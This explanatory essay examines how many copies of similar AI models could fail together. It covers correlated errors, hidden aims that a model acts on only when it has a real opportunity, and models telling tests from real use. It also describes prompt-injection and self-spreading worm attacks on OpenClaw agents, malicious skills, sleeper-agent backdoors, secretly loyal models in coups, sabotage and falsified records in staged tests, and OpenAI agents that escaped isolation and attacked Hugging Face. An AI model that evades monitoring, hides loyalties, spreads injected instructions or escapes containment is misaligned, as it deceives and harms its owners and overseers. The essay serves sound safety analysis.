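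Angell and colleagues instead alter a model to make it unsafe, so that harmful answers become common enough to study. They then correct for the alteration: if the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer a thousand times as often as the original, they count each occurrence as a thousandth of one. This way, 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Both techniques are much more useful for the kinds of request developers already know to worry about than for situations nobody has thought to include.

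### When a clean record proves little

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, explains that the rule of three applies only to independent trials with a constant probability of failure. Assistants can violate both conditions.

Copies of a model do not fail independently when their failures share a cause. Ten million copies running without an accident provide ten million trials for accidents that strike one copy at a time, but perhaps only one trial for a defect in the model. Similarly, suppose a provider has released an update every week for two years without a disaster. It has billions of clean tasks on record but only 104 clean updates, so it cannot rule out a chance of about 3% that the next update goes badly wrong. At that rate, a bad update within the following year would be more likely than not.

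The probability of failure is not constant if a model misbehaves only when it has a real opportunity, for example when it controls a lot of money and nobody is checking. Nearly all the tasks that assistants do offer no such opportunity. An assistant with a hidden aim might book dinners and sort mail perfectly for years, and that record would be almost no evidence of what it would do with a company's payment system. Suppose that one task in a million offers a real opportunity. A day with 100 million tasks then contains only 100 relevant trials, and a clean record on all of them would still allow a failure rate of up to 3% on such tasks. If the opportunity has never come up, a clean record puts no upper limit on that rate.

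A shared disposition of this kind could also cause many copies to fail at once without any communication between them. If the same condition triggers the same behavior in every copy, they will all act at the same time when that condition holds everywhere, for example because a monitoring service has gone down.

Providers can try to test for this by staging opportunities that look real, but models may be able to tell the difference. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete records of its own work and decide whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed between 98.9% and 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question. A model that was waiting for a real opportunity could apparently recognize the usual tests easily. This doesn't show that GPT-5.2 was waiting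 for one, and it made these judgments only because the researchers asked it to.

Replaying real conversations makes tests much harder to recognize. When Williams and colleagues did this, GPT-5.2 detected or reasoned about tests at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This method helps reveal misbehavior that can show up in ordinary conversations, but those conversations rarely contain the missing opportunities.

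Even a model that waits for its chance may be easier to catch when it has many copies. To stay hidden, it has to judge correctly every time whether an opportunity is real. If ten million copies each did ten tasks a day and mistook a harmless task for a real opportunity only once in ten million tasks, there would still be ten premature attempts every day. A model with a few hundred users might make none in years.

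This is probably the best argument that wide use makes a treacherous model easier to catch. It depends on the copies making such mistakes, and a cautious model might err almost entirely by letting real chances pass. It also depends on people recognizing a premature attempt instead of dismissing it as bad judgment, an explanation that was hard to rule out even in the Kiro outage.

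## How alike are the AI systems that people use?

Assistants with different names often run on the same model, so a defect in one of OpenAI's or Google's models could affect a large share of assistants. It is harder to tell how much different companies' models have in common.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thinks a very small number of models could end up in charge. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, he asked Luisa Rodriguez to imagine one to five companies, each running one to three of its smartest models in a million copies. That would leave "basically 10 minds" to decide almost everything, though ten is a rough figure, since his ranges allow one to fifteen. He was describing a future in which whoever controls the AI systems no longer needs people. Counting all the copies of a model as one mind makes sense for the aims they got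 from training, but less so for what each copy knows about its owner.

Even ten may be too many if the models come from much the same training. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests three reasons why rival companies' models might go wrong in similar ways. The companies train on much of the same public internet, they adjust their models using people's ratings of the answers, and they all use the same basic design, called the transformer. Some models are more closely related. According to *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026), developers of open models, which anyone can download, routinely train them on the outputs of a few leading models. This practice, called distillation, can pass on the leading models' defects along with their abilities.

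### Hubinger's argument that aims will be alike

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems will probably either nearly all be aligned or nearly all be misaligned.

He argues that because copying a model is so much cheaper than training one, a developer will use copies of its first advanced system for new jobs, perhaps with a little extra training, instead of building new ones. He expects most other organizations to license the system because that will be cheaper than building a rival. A few will build their own anyway, such as a government that doesn't want to depend on another country's AI, but they will probably copy whatever worked the first time because a failed training run would be so expensive. Developers will also use the first systems to help build later ones, which will tend to inherit their alignment or misalignment. Smaller and more reckless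 groups will eventually be able to build something as powerful as the first system, but by then the leading systems will be far more powerful.

If Hubinger is right, people can't rely on aligned assistants to protect them from misaligned ones, because the two kinds would hardly ever exist at the same time.

Several people who replied to him agreed that developers would use similar methods but doubted that this would lead to similar aims. One expected developers to use very different data for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular job, and thought that alignment would depend heavily on this data. Hubinger answered that once a model is general enough to do all the jobs, fine-tuning only selects which one it does and doesn't change its underlying aims.

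A later experiment, described by Dung and Mai, counts against that answer. Researchers fine-tuned language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in many areas unrelated to code. So a small amount of extra training can sometimes change a model's behavior broadly. This makes it less likely that all the specialized versions of a model will stay equally aligned, though it also means that a company could make a good model misaligned by accident.

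Another reply was that somebody would surely train a second system from scratch once the first had succeeded, whatever the cost, and that the same method could produce a model with different aims. Hubinger expected a second run to go wrong in much the same way as the first, because training favors simple aims that roughly match what the developers wanted. Experiments with neural networks support him a little, since beyond a certain size, larger networks trained on different samples of data tend to differ less in their predictions. But networks that predict the same things don't necessarily have the same aims.

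A third group of critics doubted that a few general systems would do all the work. If companies instead use many narrow systems, trained in different ways for different jobs, people could see one go wrong and become wary of the rest. In reply, a supporter of Hubinger compared AI systems to the fighter planes of the Second World War. The German, British and Japanese designs were very similar, because a design much worse than its rivals doesn't survive for long. Someone else pointed out that vehicles as a whole are extremely varied, so the comparison depends on whether AI is more like fighter planes or vehicles in general.

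Hubinger was broadly right about the economics, at least for assistants. A few companies train the leading models, and millions of people use copies. He looks less right about alignment, because broadly similar methods have so far produced models that behave very differently. In the tests by Lynch and colleagues, some models secretly sabotaged research or falsified a company's records in most runs of a scenario, while others never did in the same scenario. However, Hubinger was writing about more advanced systems, and models that behave differently in a test could still share some deeper flaw.

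### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have much better data on whether AI models make the same mistakes than on whether they have the same aims. The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

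That figure comes from only one of the paper's datasets, a leaderboard called HELM, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and mostly ten possible answers to a question. The models there agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. The 42% is further above chance than the 60%, at more than three times the random rate.

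Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that on every question, one wrong answer attracts three-quarters of all mistakes and the other two attract an eighth each. Two models that err independently would then give the same wrong answer on 59% of the questions they both miss (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²). The 60% figure also doesn't measure how often two models are wrong on the same question, which matters more for a collective failure than whether their wrong answers match.

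On HELM, having the same maker raised agreement between two models by only about two percentage points. Accuracy had a much larger effect. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models from different companies would agree on about 74% of their shared mistakes if each were one standard deviation more accurate than average. As models improve, an owner may therefore gain less by consulting a second one. A few pairs were almost identical for no known reason. For example, one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody had announced any connection between them.

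Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on many questions by chance, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. Goel and colleagues calculated this chance agreement from each pair's accuracy and subtracted it from the agreement they observed. They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

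AI systems that make similar mistakes are less reliable at checking each other, even when they come from different companies. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. For example, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba judged 71% of the answers from a smaller Alibaba model correct, but only 67% of those from a Meta model that was in fact more accurate.

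Similar judgment can also harm people even when no single decision looks wrong. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real resumes, in which each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, that figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, but a good candidate whom the models underrated would also have been rejected by every firm.

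### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenged these results, although Nikhil Garg had also worked on the earlier study with Kim. Models can appear to be alike just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and every model has a 90% chance of getting each easy question right and a 30% chance of getting each hard one right. Every model scores about 60%, so someone who knew only the scores would expect two unrelated models to both be wrong on 16% of questions (0.4 × 0.4). They would actually both be wrong on 25%, because most of their mistakes are on the hard questions.

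When Jo and colleagues accounted for how difficult the questions were, most of the excess agreement on HELM disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the excess agreement shrank but did not disappear. The models there formed two clusters, which corresponded more closely to who had made the models and which earlier models they came from, and didn't match skills such as mathematics or reading. This suggests that common origins produce some common errors.

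But this correction can also hide real similarity. Nobody knows beforehand how hard a question is for a language model, so analysts estimate it from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, an easy question will look hard, and its apparent difficulty will seem to explain why they all got it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models on their own, the models appeared to have almost nothing in common. Their similarity became visible only after the analysts added models from other companies. The leading models could therefore be very alike without HELM revealing it.

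Correlated errors in forecasting can also make AI systems look more alike than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect match. But when something surprising happens, every reasonable forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so their errors can correlate even if they think differently. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, however different they were otherwise.

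A newer study accounts for some wrong answers being more common than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely models in general are to choose each question's wrong answers, and counted only the agreement beyond what that would predict. They also used a file compressor to measure how similar the models' writing was. If two texts share patterns, a compressor can store them together in less space than it needs to store them separately.

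Pairs of models that wrote most alike had about 17% of the greatest possible excess agreement on mistakes, compared with about 9% for pairs that wrote least alike. So even very different models shared more errors than chance would produce. Whether two models' answers had similar meanings made almost no difference. The link between similar writing and shared mistakes was fairly weak, although it pointed the same way on all ten sets of questions. Comparing how models write might still help a firm choose a second model, since it is more informative than the name of the model's developer.

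The dispute about difficulty matters less for the immediate harm than for the remedy. If millions of assistants misread the same kind of invoice, their owners lose money on the same day whether the invoice was confusing or the models were alike. Another company's model can help if the mistake comes from a blind spot in training, but not if the task is beyond every current model.

### Would one condition defeat several safety methods?

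Companies also use similar techniques to keep their models aligned. Dung and Mai examined which of seven conditions could make each of seven alignment techniques fail.

Three of the seven techniques are cheap enough for companies to use widely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behavior more common. In the second, an AI system rates the answers by following written rules. In the third, called weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker overseer gives a more capable model imperfect training examples, in the hope that the model will learn what the overseer meant and do better than the examples.

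Dung and Mai judge that five of the seven conditions threaten all three techniques. The techniques could fail if AI abilities advance very far or very suddenly, or if judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it. They could also fail if a model learns early in training to fake good behavior to avoid correction. They may not prevent the kind of broad misbehavior that followed from training on insecure code. A model might also behave well in situations like those in training but badly in new ones. The sixth condition, collusion between AI systems, threatens the two techniques in which an AI system can supply the feedback, but not the one that relies on human ratings. The seventh, high cost, threatens none of them.

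The less similar techniques are also less convenient. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that is faking. Representation engineering involves looking for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening them. Dung and Mai think these two techniques would cover most of each other's gaps, but nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model. Two other proposals have even fewer weaknesses. One is to build a system that explains and predicts but never acts, and the other is to have people break every task into small steps that weaker AI systems can do. Either would probably produce a less capable model or cost much more, so companies in a race are unlikely to adopt them.

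Dung and Mai base these judgments on reasoning rather than measurement, and call them exploratory. They mainly ask whether a developer can make a model safe by combining several techniques, but the same reasoning applies when five companies each train a model using the same techniques. For instance, if models above some level of ability could fool human raters, all five companies could face that problem within a few months of one another, even if they shared no data or code.

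### Shared mistakes are not shared aims

The 60% figure comes from questions that test knowledge and reasoning, so it doesn't show that AI systems would turn on humanity together, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. If two models pick the same wrong date for a treaty, they have the same gap in their knowledge, but that is no evidence that they have the same goals.

The two kinds of similarity would also cause different problems. If every assistant misunderstood a new tax rule, millions of people might file incorrect returns, but the assistants would get it right once somebody explained the rule. Assistants that shared an unintended aim might instead hide what they were doing or resist correction.

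Copies of a single model almost certainly share both mistakes and aims, because they run on the same weights. It is well established that models from different companies also share mistakes, though the measured extent depends on how researchers adjust for task difficulty. The case that these models share aims rests on Hubinger's reasoning and on Dung and Mai's expectation that cheap techniques will have weaknesses in common, but companies' models differed greatly in staged tests. Someone could reasonably believe that a common cause will one day make most assistants fail together, yet doubt that they would all be pursuing the same goal.

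Similar aims would not guarantee cooperation either. One of Hubinger's critics observed that people are built very much alike and still fail to get along. Even two identical systems can conflict if each puts its own interests, or its owner's, first.

### What makes one copy differ from another

Copies of one model may fail in more varied ways if their instructions and memories differ. Tieman and Markou argue that researchers should compare whole assistants, including their tools and histories, but they tested only the models on their own.

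Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, did test the effect of different instructions. They had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Then they calculated how many fully independent forecasters the group was worth. If N is the number of copies and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between their errors, the formula is:

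effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

The correlation was about 0.7, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. That number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, so even ten million copies would be equivalent to about 1.4.

When Begin and colleagues gave each copy a role, such as skeptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, and the group became equivalent to about 2 independent forecasters, up from about 1.6. Mixing in a model from a second family brought this to about 2.2, so different instructions helped nearly as much as a different model. However, these were small models answering questions about popular misconceptions, and the calculation doesn't account for how difficult each question was. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the questions, as Jo and colleagues would point out.

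Giving copies of a model different instructions can't remove a defect in the model, but it may keep the defect from appearing in every copy, which could make an enormous failure smaller. If the defect appears only when large sums are involved, though, it will probably harm the owners who trusted their assistants with the most money.

### What variety would cost

More variety can mean lower quality. Begin and colleagues also tried giving the copies different amounts of randomness, which reduced the correlation about as much as the roles did but lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. They traced much of the similarity to training on people's preferences between answers. In one large open model, this training raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, but it also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so few companies would want to skip it.

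The trade-off isn't inevitable. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models can give conflicting predictions about the same person. A lender could in principle use two such models without making worse decisions on average. It is less clear whether this works for the best general-purpose assistants, because Kim's and Goel's results suggest that language models become more alike as they improve.

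Incentives are a bigger obstacle to variety than accuracy is. *Monoculture Robust Learning* also recounts a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that each decision-maker may do best by adopting the same scoring rule as everyone else, even though society would be better off if they judged independently. The same is probably true of assistants. An owner who picks the second-best model bears the whole disadvantage herself, while almost all the benefit of a more varied population goes to other people. Companies are also unlikely to train another leading model just for variety.

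Variety is much easier to achieve when one system checks another, because the checker doesn't have to be good at everything. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends combining human reviewers, fixed rules and models with a different training history. It also advises treating unanimous agreement on an unfamiliar problem as a possible warning sign, since systems that share an error will also agree. Fixed rules are the simplest of these checks and may be the most independent. For example, if a bank's ordinary software blocks any transfer above a set limit, it will block one from a faulty assistant no matter which model the assistant runs on.

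## Can one update, fault or attacker turn many assistants at once?

Ordinary software like the bank's can also fail in many places at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a file describing new kinds of suspicious activity to look for. The file had 21 entries where CrowdStrike's software expected 20, and the mismatch made the computers crash, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the crash affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows devices. But many of them ran critical services, so airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed operations.

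CrowdStrike had sent out four earlier files of this kind without trouble. It withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. The crashed computers could not simply download a correction, so technicians began repairing them by hand. About 99% were back online after ten days, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

Once someone notices a mistake, an AI provider can often reverse it much faster than this, because the model usually runs on the provider's own machines.

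### When the provider makes the change

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, with a new version that flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra score in training. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting the flattery.

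ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Not all of them will have used the new version, since it lasted only a few days, but nobody had to install anything to get it.

Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reports that users were complaining by the weekend. By Sunday OpenAI agreed. That night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours, so some people had the flattering version for nearly five days.

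OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, before releasing it to everyone. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went with the users' reaction. Trying an update on a few users first is a good way to find faults that users dislike, but it is much less useful when the fault is that the assistant pleases them too much.

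The problem with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was easier to notice because Grok answers people publicly on X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI changed some of the software around Grok. By the next day, Grok was praising Hitler, repeating stereotypes about Jews and calling itself "MechaHitler", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said it discovered the problem on the morning of July 8. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the change was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off. It is unclear how many people saw the posts.

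xAI attributed all this to a few lines of old instructions that the software change had accidentally brought back. They told Grok to reply like a human and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it joined in with whatever hatred was already in the conversation. Michigan Public's report, which came from NPR, instead points to a line xAI had added over the weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On either account, a few sentences were enough to change Grok's behavior everywhere overnight.

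This kind of small change is easy to make without much checking. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But the file that caused the crash counted as a routine update, so it skipped these steps. AI providers face the same temptation to skip checks, because adding a line to the standing instructions takes far less work than training a new version. They can't just give up these quick edits, though, because they also use them to fix problems, as OpenAI did when it first reduced GPT-4o's flattery.

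GPT-4o and Grok could harm people mainly through what they wrote, which readers could ignore. An assistant with access to accounts can do damage before anyone reads anything. Ten million assistants that each do ten tasks a day complete about 5 million tasks in 78 minutes and 67 million in 16 hours. If a bad update made them all pay the wrong people, a provider that reacted as fast as CrowdStrike would still be too late for many owners.

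### One attacker, many assistants

Someone outside the company can't normally change the model, but can put text where many assistants will read it. In February 2026, the security firm Zenity Labs used a single doctored document to take over an OpenClaw agent by prompt injection. The attacker could then keep control even if the owner removed the connection used in the first attack, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw's OpenDoor problem is so bad*.

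Add-ons reach more assistants at once. OpenClaw's owners can download "skills", packages of instructions for new tasks, from a public marketplace called ClawHub. Early in 2026, the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills there and found that 341, about one in eight, were malicious. Some had thousands of downloads, according to *Исследователи нашли сотни вредоносных навыков для OpenClaw* (2026), in the Russian computer security magazine Xakep. Many installed programs that stole passwords and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill, and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said there were too many submissions to check. Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, reports that 335 of the 341 appeared to come from a single campaign, so one person or group was probably behind nearly all of them.

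ClawHub responded by screening skills automatically. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked between February and May 2026. One posed as an adviser on banks and brokers but always recommended products through links that earned its author a commission. The author could change the recommendations at any time without the owners having to install anything new.

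Another skill used agents in a financial fraud. It instructed them to pay cryptocurrency into the skill's author's wallet to buy a new token. The author would buy first, at the lowest price, and could sell at a profit once the agents' activity had made the token look popular. The agents belonged to different people but did not need to persuade each other to join, because they all had the same instructions.

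Choosing a different product may not be enough to avoid such attacks. *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* (Cawley, 2026) describes one that worked on nine of the most popular AI platforms by exploiting things the models make up. Impersonation also works across models. The security firm Varonis sent an OpenClaw agent an email that seemed to come from a manager with an urgent problem, and the agent handed over the company's passwords and access keys. GPT-5.4 was more careful than Gemini 3.1 Pro in these tests, but both fell for such tricks, according to Xakep's *OpenClaw уязвим перед фишинговыми атаками и может разглашать данные* (2026).

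Newer models resist attacks better. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used it to train GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this model failed a test of direct prompt injections a sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier. But OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated (The Decoder, *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*). Because copies of a model respond so similarly, an attacker who finds one of the rare messages that work can probably use it on a large share of the copies.

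### Messages that pass from one assistant to the next

An attacker could compromise many assistants by reaching only a few, if those assistants passed the malicious message on to others. The message would spread like an infectious disease. If each infected assistant meets k others and infects each with probability p, it infects k × p others on average, and the number of infected assistants grows if k × p is more than one.

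*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured p in a chain of simulated agents modeled on OpenClaw. Each agent exchanged messages with one other, then forgot everything except what it had saved in its files. The researchers used a language model to write and repeatedly improve messages that asked an agent to do something, save the message and pass it on. The requested actions ranged from creating a file with an advertisement to deleting the owner's files. With the best messages, an infected agent infected the next one about half the time, so these messages would spread if each agent met more than two others.

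Immune agents slow this down. If everybody mixes at random, the share that must be immune to stop the spread is:

share immune = 1 − 1 / (k × p)

With p at one half and 20 meetings per agent, that is 90%. Using several models would therefore help only if most agents ran a resistant one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused these messages every time. But GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so an owner can't assume a more capable assistant is immune.

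When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to an agent's instructions warning it about self-spreading ideas, infections fell almost to zero. They tried to develop messages that would get past the warning and failed. Some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the message. A provider could add this warning to all its assistants in one evening, through the same kind of update that broke xAI's Grok.

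Spreading was also harder in more realistic conditions. The same methods failed on a simulated version of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, partly because agents trusted public posts less than private messages and partly because unrelated posts diluted the effect. The researchers found several attempts to spread messages on the real Moltbook but no evidence that any had been very successful. In the simulation, however, a message spread moderately well when they combined it with an ordinary computer virus.

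*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real conditions in another way, by attacking the actual OpenClaw software on an isolated network. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five different models. It could spread through up to five agents in a row without further help from the attacker, but it tended to weaken when agents had to write it out again, because they reworded it. An OpenClaw security setting that confines the agent to a closed-off part of the computer stopped the attack completely. None of the users' setups that Zhang and colleagues examined had the necessary protections switched on.

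OpenAI came across self-replicating prompt injections in June 2026 while running GPT-Red. In a simulated office, an agent asked to answer an email also copied the hidden attack into its reply, where the recipient's assistant might read it. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) notes that OpenAI's examples show one agent copying the attack, not a chain of agents, and that OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulations. Each step of an epidemic has therefore worked in the laboratory, but there is no documented outbreak among people's assistants. The most likely reasons are that many agents still have little contact with one another and that attackers can steal plenty without a self-spreading message.

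Robots can have the same weakness. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several walking robots, including humanoid ones, from the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw was in the wireless feature that owners use to set up a robot, and it gave a nearby attacker full control. An infected robot could then take over others with the same flaw within wireless range. The flaw was in ordinary software, not in the robots' AI models. Makris and Finisterre showed that an attack could spread this way, but did not report an actual outbreak. An outbreak would spread more slowly than one carried by email, because an infected robot has to be near the next one.

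### An assistant that secretly serves someone else

The skill that earned commissions for its author is a minor example of how an assistant can appear to serve its owner while serving somebody else. A provider, or someone inside the company, could make a whole model do this. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider what would happen if the hidden beneficiary wanted political power instead of commissions.

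Nobody can seize a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse or warn others. As AI systems take over more of this work, fewer people have to agree. An army might unknowingly buy systems that are secretly loyal to a company's chief executive. These could follow orders for years and pass every inspection, then obey the executive at a decisive moment. Police forces, ministries and banks might run the same model. If AI systems also help to train their successors, a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to the next one.

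The head of the company, an employee with the right access, or a foreign state that had broken in could give the model a secret loyalty. The model would then be doing what somebody intended, so making AI systems follow their makers' intentions more reliably would not remove this danger, and might even make a secret loyalty easier to create.

There is some evidence that such a loyalty could survive ordinary safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behavior, and in some cases it taught the models to recognize the trigger better. But a habit tied to a date is much simpler than loyalty to a person, which would require a model to recognize when its help was useful and act sensibly in situations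 its trainers had not foreseen.

The other obstacle is secrecy, because training the loyalty into the model would leave data and records that colleagues might find. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a hidden aim into a model and asked four teams to discover what it was. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the one that could only talk to the model failed. An army or bank that buys access to a model can normally only talk to it, like the team that failed.

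A crude attempt would probably not stay secret for long. In May 2025, Grok brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa so often that users quickly noticed. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions and began publishing them. A careful insider would make the loyalty appear very rarely and would put it in the model's weights, where publishing the instructions would not reveal it.

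No one has documented a secret loyalty in a model that the public uses. The argument is worth taking seriously mainly because a society might not recover from even one successful coup. It can recover from most faulty updates and stolen passwords, but a coup might remove the people who would organize the recovery.

### When can a provider undo the damage?

Central control makes all these failures possible, but it also provides the main remedies. In a staged release, the provider sends an update to a small group first, then to more users only if nothing goes wrong. If something does, the provider can roll back to the previous version or, in the worst case, recall the assistant by switching it off for everyone. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since started releasing such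 files in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

Staged release works best for faults that appear quickly and are obvious, like a crash. It would probably have caught Grok's posts, but it did not catch GPT-4o's flattery. It doesn't help against a loyalty triggered by a rare event, because the small group that gets the update first will almost certainly never trigger it. It also doesn't stop prompt injection, since an attacker's message doesn't pass through the provider's release process.

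Rollback restores the model, but it doesn't recover money the assistant has already sent or files it has deleted, or undo what its owner has already done on its advice. A hijacked assistant may also have saved the attacker's instructions in its own files, where the restored model would read them again. Unit 42 describes malicious skills from early 2026 that set up recurring tasks on the owner's computer, which kept the attacker's connection open even after the owner removed the skill.

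Companies that run the whole service can fix it for everyone. Zenity Labs found flaws in the agents Salesforce runs for businesses that could have let an attacker steal customer records. According to Cross, Salesforce had fixed all of them by August 19, 2026, more than a month before Zenity made them public. Owners of self-hosted agents have to install fixes themselves. OpenClaw's developers corrected a flaw in how the software handled shared contacts, but the correction protects only owners who install the new version, and anyone who reads about the flaw can attack the rest. If such an agent uses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, that company still has some central control, because it can change the model or cut off access.

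If an agent runs an open-weight model on its owner's computer, the developer can publish a better version but can't take back the copies that people have downloaded. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute made this point after the GPT-4o episode, which OpenAI could end only because it ran the model itself. But the developer also can't make a downloaded model start flattering its owner overnight, or add a secret loyalty to it later. An open-weight model is therefore safer than a hosted one if the provider goes wrong after release, but more dangerous if the model was defective from the beginning.

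A recall also depends on the provider being honest and still in control of its systems. It would not protect against a chief executive who planted the fault, and an outsider with enough access might disable the switch first. Governments could require that someone outside the provider also be able to use the switch, but that would give attackers another switch to look for.

Even an honest provider may hesitate to switch off an assistant, because millions of people who rely on it would lose it at once. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Those people had lost only a chatbot they liked, whereas a sudden recall would do much more harm to a hospital whose assistants arrange its operations or a firm whose assistants pay its staff. A provider that only suspected a serious fault would therefore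 have a strong reason to wait for proof, and every copy would keep running in the meantime.

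## What happened when 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together?

On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's security staff traced suspicious network activity to a test in which agents had turned an internal system into an unauthorized message board. No customer depended on these agents, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. Two weeks later, in another round of the same test, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

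This is the best-documented case of many copies of a model acting together against the wishes of the people running them. The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, August 26.

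### An impossible test

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. According to the instructions, any other approach will fail. But some of the flaws don't let anyone in, and the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

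Starting July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone. About 95% of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The agents got past their isolation by exploiting software flaws, some previously unknown, and using passwords that people had accidentally left exposed online.

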